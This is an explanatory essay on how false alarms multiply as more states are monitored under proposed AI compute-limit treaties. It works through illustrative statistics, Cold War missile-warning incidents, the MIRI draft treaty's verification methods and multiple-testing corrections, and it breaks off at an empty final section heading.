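# False alarms in agreements to limit AI: what happens as more states join

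## How false alarms add up as more states are monitored

Under proposed international agreements on AI, states would limit some part of the work behind advanced AI systems, such as the number of specialised chips a country may run or the amount of computation a developer may use to train one model. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists. Most proposals include verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as the processes and tools that make one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, usually by catching breaches. Verification depends on measurements, and because measurements contain errors, there will sometimes be false alarms, in which a state that keeps every rule looks as if it has cheated.

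Suppose a state has promised to hold no more than 100,000 advanced chips and holds exactly 100,000. Inspectors cannot count the chips one by one, so they estimate the number from sales records, electricity use and the state's own declarations. This estimate, called the compliance signal, is too high in some periods and too low in others for reasons unrelated to cheating. Statisticians call that variation noise and describe its typical size by the standard deviation. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips. Inspectors flag the state when the estimate is above an alarm threshold. If they set the threshold at 100,000, they will flag this honest state about half the time. If they set it at roughly 111,600, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the true number, they will flag the state in about one review out of a hundred. The chance that one review flags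 one complying state is the false-alarm rate, written *a* from here on, and in this case it is 1%. A higher threshold would reduce it further but would let larger breaches go undetected.

An error of 5,000 chips in 100,000 is an optimistic assumption. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through 2025. This unit converts different chips into the computing power of one Nvidia model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two separate methods to estimate China's whole stock at about 2.8 million, but treats that figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Outsiders made these estimates without China's cooperation. A treaty with declarations and inspections should allow much better ones, but nobody has yet measured how much better, so the 1% used below and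 all the numbers derived from it are illustrations.

Even one state will produce a false alarm eventually. If inspectors review it every quarter for five years, and each review has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that it passes all 20 reviews is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

### From one state to many

Much of the thinking about AI limits starts with two countries. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) takes as its reference case a treaty under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, but adds that a real regime would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) starts with a few leading countries, but notes in a footnote that states outside the agreement would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or otherwise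 blocked. Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued that efforts to limit weapons must sooner or later involve all states, and that this makes verification more complex. So there is steady pressure to monitor more states.

The effect on false alarms follows from a short calculation. A complying state passes one review with probability 1 − *a*. If the errors in different states are independent, meaning that a high reading in one state tells you nothing about the reading in another, then the chance that all *n* states pass is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them fails to pass, the group false-alarm rate, is what remains:

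group false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

Repeated reviews enter in the same way as additional states. Over *k* reviews the exponent becomes *n* × *k*, which is why 20 states in one review and one state over 20 reviews both come out at 18%. With *a* = 1%:

| Monitored states, all complying | Chance of at least one false alarm in one review | The same over 20 quarterly reviews (five years) | Average number of false alarms in five years |
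|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 18% | 98% | 4 |
| 50 | 40% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 190 | 85% | over 99.9% | 38 |

For small groups the rate is close to *n* × *a*, so doubling the membership nearly doubles it. The growth then slows, because the rate cannot pass 100% and because several false alarms may fall in the same review. The average number of false alarms keeps rising in a straight line, and is probably the more useful column for the officials who have to deal with them. On average, a review with a false alarm would occur about every twelve and a half years with two states, every 16 months with 20 states, and every three and a half months with 190 states (nearly the membership of the United Nations), which is hardly longer than the time between reviews.

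False alarms can also coincide by chance. With 20 complying states, there is about a 1.7% chance that two or more trip the threshold in any one review, and about a 29% chance that this happens at least once over five years. A government that sees two flags in one quarter may well suspect that the two states are cheating together.

The *n* in the formula is strictly the number of tests, and inspectors might run several on each state, such as checks of chip inventories, electricity use and network traffic. If they apply five separate tests to each of 20 states and any one test can raise a flag, there are 100 tests per review and the group rate rises from 18% to 63%. Factories have long had the same problem. Thomas Bzik, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, describes a machine that takes a reading every four minutes and has alarm limits so wide that a healthy process crosses them only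 once in about 370 readings. At 360 readings a day, that is still nearly one false alarm a day. When he simulated a day in which nothing was wrong, there were three false alarms.

### Errors that all states share

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some will not be. Inspectors may use the same registry of chip sales for every state, or the same method of estimating computation from electricity use. A mistake in either will push many readings in the same direction. Bzik notes that correlation between measurements sometimes comes only from the measuring system they share.

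In the extreme case, every false alarm comes from a fault that affects all states at once. The group false-alarm rate is then 1% whether the treaty has two members or 190, but each fault flags every member. The average number of false alarms is the same as it would be if the errors were independent. Twenty states still produce an average of 0.2 per review, but the false alarms come in batches of 20, about once in a hundred reviews.

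The true group rate would presumably lie in between. If half of each state's 1% comes from a shared fault and half from errors of its own, the group rate for 20 states is about 10%. However the errors overlap, the group rate must lie between *a* and *n* × *a*, or between 1% and 20% for 20 states. The independent case, at 18%, is close to that maximum, so the table tends to overstate the group rate.

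It is harder to judge whether a shared fault is easier to tolerate. If inspectors flag all 20 members in one morning, most people will suspect the instrument. A fault that affects only the states that buy from one chip manufacturer is worse, because it would look like a bloc breaking the rules together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes a well-known shared error in a warning system. In November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet missile attack. The system was built to pass its data on, so the simulated attack went out across the American nuclear command network. Many screens showed the same attack, but this was very weak evidence of a real one because their data came from a single tape.

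### How many states really count

The formula also gives every member the same false-alarm rate, which is unrealistic because AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, inventoried data centres from public records and found that the United States had 67% of the world's AI-oriented capacity in 2024. If published construction plans are carried out, the United States, China and the United Kingdom would together hold 81% in 2030, and the ten largest countries 93%. Epoch AI, using customs records instead, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

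ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites an analysis by University of Oxford researchers that found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries and none in more than 150. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries have AI chips in their cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), and that 24 of them have the equipment to train models as well as run them. A count of cloud regions would miss data centres that no cloud company operates, so it is better read as a minimum.

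If only those 24 countries could produce a false alarm, a treaty with 190 signatories would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm per review, instead of 85%. If only ten could, the chance would be about 10%.

A more careful calculation gives each state its own false-alarm rate. The effective number of monitored states, meaning the number of typical large states that would produce the same group rate, is approximately the sum of all members' rates divided by the rate of a typical large state. If ten large states have a rate of 1% and 180 small states have a rate of 0.01%, the rates sum to 11.8%, so the treaty behaves like one with about 12 members and has a group rate of 11%. If the small states' rate is instead 0.1%, still only a tenth of the large states' rate, the treaty behaves like one with 28 members and the group rate is about 24%. The 180 states with almost no hardware then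 contribute more false alarms than the ten that have nearly all of it.

So it matters a great deal whether the false-alarm rate in a country without AI data centres is almost zero or just small, and this depends on what inspectors look for there. Counting declared chips in a country that has none will rarely produce a false alarm. A search for hidden sites could, since other large buildings also draw a lot of power. Trade records could too. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion dollars of exports. She calls the gap consistent with smuggling and rightly claims no more, since two countries' customs records can also differ for ordinary reasons. A gap like this can raise suspicion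 about a country because goods pass through it, even if it runs few chips.

### What share of the alarms is real

All of this concerns states that comply. Some will not, and then an alarm may be right. To find how often it is, one needs two more quantities: the detection probability, which is the chance that a review flags a real breach of a given size, and the chance that a state is in breach to begin with. Suppose detection is 80% and the chance of a breach is 0.5% per state and review. For one state in one review,

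- the chance of a correct alarm is 0.5% × 80% = 0.40%;
- the chance of a false alarm is 99.5% × 1% = 0.995%.

About 29% of alarms (0.40 out of 1.395) are correct and the other 71% are false, even though the test is 80 times more likely to flag a cheating state than an honest one. Most alarms are false because only one state in 200 cheats in this example, and each of the many honest states has a small chance of being wrongly flagged.

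The share of alarms that are real does not depend on the number of states, because real and false alarms both grow in proportion to it. Over five years, 20 states would produce on average 5.6 alarms, of which 1.6 are real, and 190 states would produce 53, of which 15 are real. Members of the larger treaty would have about ten times as many alarms to investigate, but no reason to give any single alarm less credence.

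The share of alarms that are real stays the same as states join only if new members resemble the old ones. If later members breach the limit a tenth as often (0.05% rather than 0.5%) and inspectors test them with the same 1% error rate, only about 4% of their alarms will be real, and the overall share will fall as they join.

The breach rate also depends on the verification itself. American officials negotiating with the Soviet Union wanted systems that returned unambiguous evidence. O'Neill (1991), using a simple model of verification, concluded that a more ambiguous scheme can be better both at deterring breaches and at avoiding false alarms. The arithmetic above shows one way this can happen. Suppose better inspections raise detection to 95% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, and potential cheats notice, so the breach rate drops from 0.5% to 0.1%. Breaches fall and alarms per state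 fall by more than half, but the share of alarms that are real also falls, from 29% to 16%. A critic could cite the lower share as proof that the system had got worse.

### An alarm is not yet a crisis

The 98% in the table is the chance that *something* goes wrong in five years with 20 states. It would be the chance that the agreement ends only if the other members walked out at the first flag. Let *q* be the probability that a given false alarm ends the agreement. The chance that one state in one review both triggers a false alarm and brings the agreement down is *a* × *q*, so over *k* reviews

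chance of collapse = 1 − (1 − *a* × *q*)^(*n* × *k*)

With *q* = 5%, 20 states and 20 reviews, the chance that a false alarm ends the treaty within five years is about 18%. It is 4% at *q* = 1% and 63% at *q* = 25%. These figures are also illustrations, but they show how much the outcome depends on what governments do after an alarm, which inspectors do not control. Adding members raises the risk even when *q* is low. At *q* = 5%, the five-year risk is 2% for a treaty with two states and 85% for one with 190 states that have the same false alarm rate. To bring the larger treaty's risk back to 18%, its members would have to let no more than about one false alarm in 190 end the treaty.

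American missile warning in the Cold War suggests that an organisation can handle a great many alarms without escalating to the highest level. The Harvard Crimson reported that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what their missile displays showed, and another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack. They also called five of the more serious threat assessment conferences, but had never called a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. None of the 148 alarms led to one, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% per alarm, so the record suggests that *q* is low but doesn't show how low.

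The individual episodes show what kept it low. In June 1980 NORAD computers twice produced false alerts, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive account based on declassified documents. Other warning systems showed nothing unusual, and commanders called the measures off. Radar stations had provided the same check in the 1979 training tape incident. After the 1980 alerts, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to President Carter, in a memo that Time later described, that the automated parts of the system might give misleading indications from time to time, but that there was no chance of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data alone. Brown accepted that *a* would not be zero and relied on *q* being low. The alerts still had political consequences, and Senators Hart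 and Goldwater (1980) reported on them to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

One reason not to carry this reassurance straight over to a treaty is that *q* changes with politics. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits part of the calm in 1979 to low tension between Washington and Moscow, which made officers sceptical from the start. When tension is high, every alarm is more dangerous, and the formula misses this because it holds *q* constant. A low *q* is not always a good sign either. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts, and people who are used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one.

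The American officers were also judging their own instruments, in private, and none of them wanted a war. A treaty alarm goes to 20 governments, some of which may be looking for a way out. Daley draws this distinction for nuclear verification, where false alarms have measurable rates, but political actors decide how much risk is tolerable and sometimes exploit real uncertainty for their own ends. A government that already wants to leave can use any alarm as its reason. If its departure is enough to end the agreement, *q* is close to 1, and the five-year figure for 20 states rises back towards 98%.

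## What proposed AI agreements would measure, and where the errors come from

How often an honest state trips an alarm depends on what inspectors measure and how many innocent things can disturb the measurement. Two proposals go into the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on nearly all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

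### Who joins and what they limit

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would start as the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A staff organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Both countries would also run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to pass them everything it learned, a right other members would not have.

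The main limits concern training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. States would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The ceiling would be 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the treaty starts. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. States would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor.

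A country's total stock of chips has no limit, unlike in the example of 100,000 chips above. The Council could cap yearly production, however. Inspectors would mostly look for undeclared clusters of chips and for forbidden work on declared ones.

Plan A is closer to a two-party deal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms control agreement, in which two countries jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, presents it as a proposal and not a forecast. Semafor describes it as a temporary pause in frontier research. A secondhand summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts that pause in the mid-2030s, after several years of fast growth, and says the two governments would track 98.5%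 of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites".

If that summary is right, the two plans would produce different kinds of false alarm. A very large training run is a breach under the MIRI draft wherever it happens, but large runs would be normal for years under Plan A, so its inspectors would have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones.

### Which signals work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be when one state checks another, for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The table gives their ratings for six methods and their estimate of how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP.

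| | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach the ban | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | no | no |
| Electricity use | very useful | very useful | no | no | no |
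| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

Remote methods miss some clusters that are large enough to break an agreement. A thousand H100s could finish a banned run in under two weeks, and electricity data would not reveal them. To find clusters this small, inspectors have to rely on paperwork, visits and informants.

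These ratings are judgements. Scher and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for any method, and none appears to have been published for any of these signals in AI verification. One reason is that some of the equipment does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure monitoring mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years, and the summary of Plan A allows one to two years for its verification technology.

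The closest thing to an error figure is a guess at how many chips inspectors would miss. In a post on whether states could cheat, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team put the number between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but said nobody knows. Plan A's 98.5% leaves 1.5% untracked. If China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, the untracked share there would be about 42,000.

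Neither figure shows how often an honest state would come under suspicion, but missed chips and false alarms are connected. According to the table, 10,000 H100-equivalents in one place could reach the ban threshold in little more than a day. Governments that fear a hidden stock of that size will want to investigate small discrepancies, most of which have innocent explanations.

### Counting chips

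Under the draft, every state sends the Technical Body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where they exist. Inspectors can compare it with manufacturers' sales records and with what they find in the buildings.

Chip failures alone will produce gaps in the register. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so if an operator throws away failed chips without the paperwork, the register will show the same gap as if the chips had been sent to a secret site. The normal size of this gap is unclear because, according to the MIRI post, the team knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. If 1% of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 fail each quarter and staff correctly record 95% of the failures,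 50 chips will be missing at the next update, three times the number that the draft allows outside monitored buildings.

Chip transfers also cause errors. States would announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, but a shipment in transit when two countries update their registers may appear in both or in neither. One clerical error then raises questions about two states at once, and it will look as if they are hiding something together. Smuggling is another source of error, since a state whose traders secretly sent chips abroad would have fewer chips than its register lists, even if its government knew nothing about it. That government would bear some responsibility, because the draft requires each government to ensure that all large clusters in its territory are declared. But it would not be cheating, and a measurement cannot distinguish its shortfall from a cheater's.

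The definition of a cluster also causes errors. Chips count together if they are in the same place, linked by fast connections or working on the same task. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-chip servers in one building. If three university departments in the same building each bought one of these servers, the university would be over the limit even though nobody had decided to build a cluster.

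Finding more chips than the register lists suggests secret purchases, while finding fewer suggests that someone has moved chips to a hidden site. If inspectors add a second alarm threshold as far below the true number as the first is above it, each state's false-alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 states rises from 18% to 33%.

Most of these errors would occur independently in each state. A lost certificate in Kenya, for example, has no effect on Norway's count. The exception is errors in the shared sales records described earlier. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors of the kind used in those chips, so a mistake at either company could affect the counts of almost every member.

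### Electricity and heat

One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes substations and power lines that satellites can see, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images. Intelligence services could probably find data centres of about that size or larger, according to Scher and colleagues.

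Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have power needs comparable to those of AI data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Ordinary data centres, which store files and run websites, are harder to rule out because they have the same cooling equipment and steady demand. AI chips now often share halls with ordinary ones. The draft asks states to separate them, partly so that inspectors can tell what they are looking at, but Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be worth the trouble.

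Even when a site holds AI chips, inspectors have to convert megawatts into computing power, and the answer depends on which chips they assume. If a site draws seven megawatts and its chips are half as efficient as H100s, it has the computing power of 5,000 H100s, but an inspector who assumes H100s will report 10,000. If inspectors used the same conversion method everywhere, this error would recur in every state with older hardware. Hot weather could also push up readings across a whole region in the same month, because it raises the demand for cooling. Electricity is therefore the signal most likely to flag neighbouring or similar states at the same time.

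### Visits

A visit can settle many of these doubts. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is, and they want inspections to confirm or disprove what the remote methods suggest. Suppose satellite images wrongly point to a hidden site in an honest state in 5% of reviews, and inspectors wrongly confirm the suspicion in 1% of visits. If the two errors are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing the state after both steps is 0.05% per review.

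The calculation assumes that the visit takes place. Under the draft, a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a friendly country's. The Council can order at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, enough for occasional alarms but not for a sweep of factories in a large economy.

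The draft also gives the inspected state 24 hours to open the site. Officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave during that time, but if they then find an empty hall, a suspicious government can still believe that someone removed the chips before they entered. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to military and intelligence data centres and rely more on automatic monitoring there, so a false alarm would be hardest to clear up at the sites that rivals suspect most.

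### What the chips compute

Finding the chips does not show how they are being used. States would still be allowed to run existing models for their users (inference), and the same hardware can also train new models. The draft lists several ways to tell training from inference, including on-site inspectors and cameras, power and network traffic measurements, operator declarations, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

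Outside estimates of a training run's size are imprecise. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, a cluster of 1,000 H100s performs about 0.7 × 10^24 operations in eight days, which is under the ban's threshold. An inspector who knows only the hardware and the hours and assumes full speed will calculate 1.4 × 10^24 and report a breach. The operator's logs would reduce the error if the inspector trusted them.

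Heavy network traffic also suggests training, because with the methods of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does. If companies adopt a new way of serving users that spreads each answer over many chips, their traffic will begin to resemble training, and the monitoring software will flag it everywhere in the same few weeks. Errors in classifying work are probably the most strongly shared across states, because the same software would monitor every state and make the same mistakes. Reruns have a milder version of this problem, because large computations on many chips do not always give identical results twice, even when the operator has been honest.

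Some disputes would come from unclear definitions rather than measurement errors. A company might take parts of an old model, add new ones and train the result with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If that counts as a new model, the run is under the ceiling for new models and needs approval. If it counts as further training of an old model, the run is three times the ceiling for further training and is banned. The research limits are even vaguer, and the MIRI post says that the team has no good working definition of restricted research. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved techniques and treat anything not on the list as evidence of forbidden research. If a programmer independently wrote an unusual shortcut, it would then count as evidence against her country. No one can calculate a false-alarm rate for such cases, because people could reasonably disagree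 about whether the state was complying.

Under the draft treaty, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer who underestimated the size of a training run, or put it in the wrong category, would therefore initially be suspected of the treaty's worst breach.

Inspection would get harder over time if some research continued despite the limits. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that pace, the current threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters in more places.

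### Informants and intelligence

At the smallest sizes, detection depends largely on people reporting violations. The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and obliges members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This should make real breaches easier to find, but it will also bring in some false reports. An employee on a secret military project may know that a hall is full of chips but not that they are used for weather forecasting. Another may exaggerate in the hope of getting asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, and their only worry is that states may see this as bribing citizens to defect.

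Inspectors would also interview researchers and keep track of where they work. They could wrongly suspect people who stop publishing because they have retired, fallen ill or taken a job at a bank. Leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff. If inspectors follow all of them, and have one chance in a thousand of wrongly suspecting each person in a quarter, they will have an average of five false suspicions per quarter. Most of these would fall on the United States and China, where most of the researchers are.

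Mistakes by individual informants should be independent across states. Errors in intelligence reports are less independent, because services trade information. Under the usual rule, which Scher and colleagues mention as a model, a service may not pass on another's information without permission. The Technical Body could receive reports about the same building from two governments, have no way to find out that both came from one source, and so count a single error as confirmation.

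### From suspicion to response

The draft sets numerical limits on what states may do, but no statistical threshold for raising an alarm. It requires only that evidence of a breach be "credible". It also sets no fixed date for inspectors to judge a state. The registers come every 90 days and a conference reviews the whole treaty every three years, but monitoring of declared sites is continuous and any member can raise a concern on any day. This creates many more chances for error than the four reviews a year assumed earlier.

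The rules for consultation are much more precise. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI. If the complaining state is not satisfied, it can ask the Council to investigate or to order an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres.

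Members may also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Under the draft, they need "credible evidence", and the action must be "necessary and proportionate" and is meant as a last resort. But a state can skip the gentler steps in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no treaty can force them to. Whether the facts can be established in time depends on how long a secret project would need to succeed.

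The procedure should lower *q*, the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, because it gives the accused state a hearing within days. The exit rules also help. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its covered clusters, so a government would lose a lot by using a false alarm as an excuse to leave. But those rules would be difficult to apply to the United States or China, which hold most of the chips. The emergency clause raises *q* because it allows a single mistaken government to attack an honest one.

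### Where diplomacy stands

No government has adopted either plan, and current negotiations are about much smaller things. On 20 September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his government had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he did not explain how it would work. The only threshold anyone has described, in Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, is that an incident must "rise to the level of national security threats". Each government would apparently decide for itself what meets that test.

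It is not entirely clear whether the United States and China have agreed to the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for the channel. In October, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin still called the agreement "apparent" in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reported that Bessent was proposing the channel and assumed Beijing would accept.

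Lee and Hedlin also doubt that either government would have much to report. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. China's government has more power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share the oversight. The channel would have no limit to verify, but it could become a place to ask about a suspicious event before accusing anyone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the wider dialogue between the two countries to prepare verification measures.

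A larger group of countries wants to go further. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office published it with 22 signatures: two from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries, and one from the president of the European Commission. Three of the countries signed through their foreign ministers. The signatories ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

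To enforce a capability threshold, verifiers would have to test finished models instead of relying on the signals above, and those tests would have their own error rates. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch. About 82% of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's count went to the United States and China, so a treaty among the signatories would cover less than a fifth of it. Two days before the launch, Trump had promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and at the APEC summit in November he rejected international curbs on AI.

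## A compute limit among twenty states, worked through in numbers

The MIRI draft leaves the alarm threshold open, but an invented agreement can show the drawbacks of setting one. Twenty states, as many as signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, each promise to hold no more than 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example, and every honest state again holds exactly that many. Inspectors estimate each state's stock once a month. Their errors again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips, and are independent across months and states. A cheating state holds 105,000 chips, so its readings average one standard deviation above the limit. The extra 5,000 chips would be a serious breach, because at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 5,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in two or three days.

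A single reading is weak evidence of cheating, since an honest state will produce one above 105,000 about twice a year. Inspectors therefore average nine monthly readings before judging a state. High and low errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 5,000 divided by the square root of nine, or about 1,670 chips. The cheat's surplus is now three standard deviations instead of one.

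### Stricter thresholds

Suppose the inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate for each state. They flag any state whose nine-month average is above about 102,700 chips, and they catch a cheat 91% of the time. But with 20 honest states, they will wrongly flag at least one in 64% of reviews. To bring this group false-alarm rate down to 5%, they have to raise the threshold for every state.

| Monitored states | False-alarm rate per state | Alarm threshold (nine-month average) | Group false-alarm rate | Detection probability |
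|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, no correction | 5% | 102,700 | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 103,300 | 5% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 104,700 | 5% | 58% |
| 190 | 0.027% | 105,800 | 5% | 32% |

With 190 states, the threshold is higher than the cheat's true stock. Inspectors would catch the cheat only if they happened to overestimate its stock by enough to cross the threshold.

The per-state rates in the table come from the Šidák correction, named after the Czech statistician Zbyněk Šidák. It runs the group false-alarm formula backwards. If *g* is the group rate that members will tolerate, each state gets

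*a* = 1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*n*)

The older Bonferroni correction divides *g* by *n*, which gives 0.25% instead of 0.256% for 20 states. The two hardly differ in strictness, but Šidák's figure is exact only when errors in different states are independent. Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the errors overlap, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their individual chances. A treaty whose inspectors use the same sales records everywhere would be safer with Bonferroni, though the correction would be stricter than it needs to be, because shared errors lower the group rate.

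When 170 small countries join the original 20, the correction makes inspectors less likely to catch a breach in the original members (32% instead of 58%), although nothing about those members or their chips has changed. The inspectors could instead split the 5% unevenly. If ten large states get 0.4% each and the other 180 share the remaining 1%, detection is 64% in the large states and drops to 19% in the small ones. That looks like a sensible trade if hardly any of the small states could run 5,000 extra chips. But the large states, which have the power to refuse, would have to accept a false-alarm rate about 70 times that of the others.

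### Limiting the share of false alarms instead

A different approach, which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of raising any false alarm. Their procedure starts from each state's p-value, the chance that an honest state would produce an average at least as high as the one observed. Inspectors list the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit: 0.25% for the first, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third, and so on up to 5%. They find the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, then flag that state and every state before it.

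Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Under Bonferroni's correction at 5%, three of the differences counted as real. Under the new procedure, the reduction in deaths also counted, making four.

If no state cheats, every alarm is false, so limiting the share of false alarms to 5% also limits the group false-alarm rate to 5%. Detection improves when several states cheat. With five cheats among the 20, each has about a 75% chance of being detected, by a rough calculation, against 58% under the Šidák correction. But the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 15 honest states rises from under 4% to about one in six.

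This has a serious drawback for a treaty, because the verdict on one state would depend on the readings of others. Take a state with a p-value of 0.9%. If no other state looks suspicious, it stays clear. If three others have lower p-values, its limit becomes 1% and inspectors flag it on the same evidence. Its government could fairly complain that it was accused because of what other states did. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also assumes that errors are independent. One use they had in mind was screening, such as sifting many chemicals for a possible drug, where later testing weeds out the false leads. Their method is therefore much better suited to deciding where to send inspectors than to deciding whether to accuse a government.

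### Longer reviews

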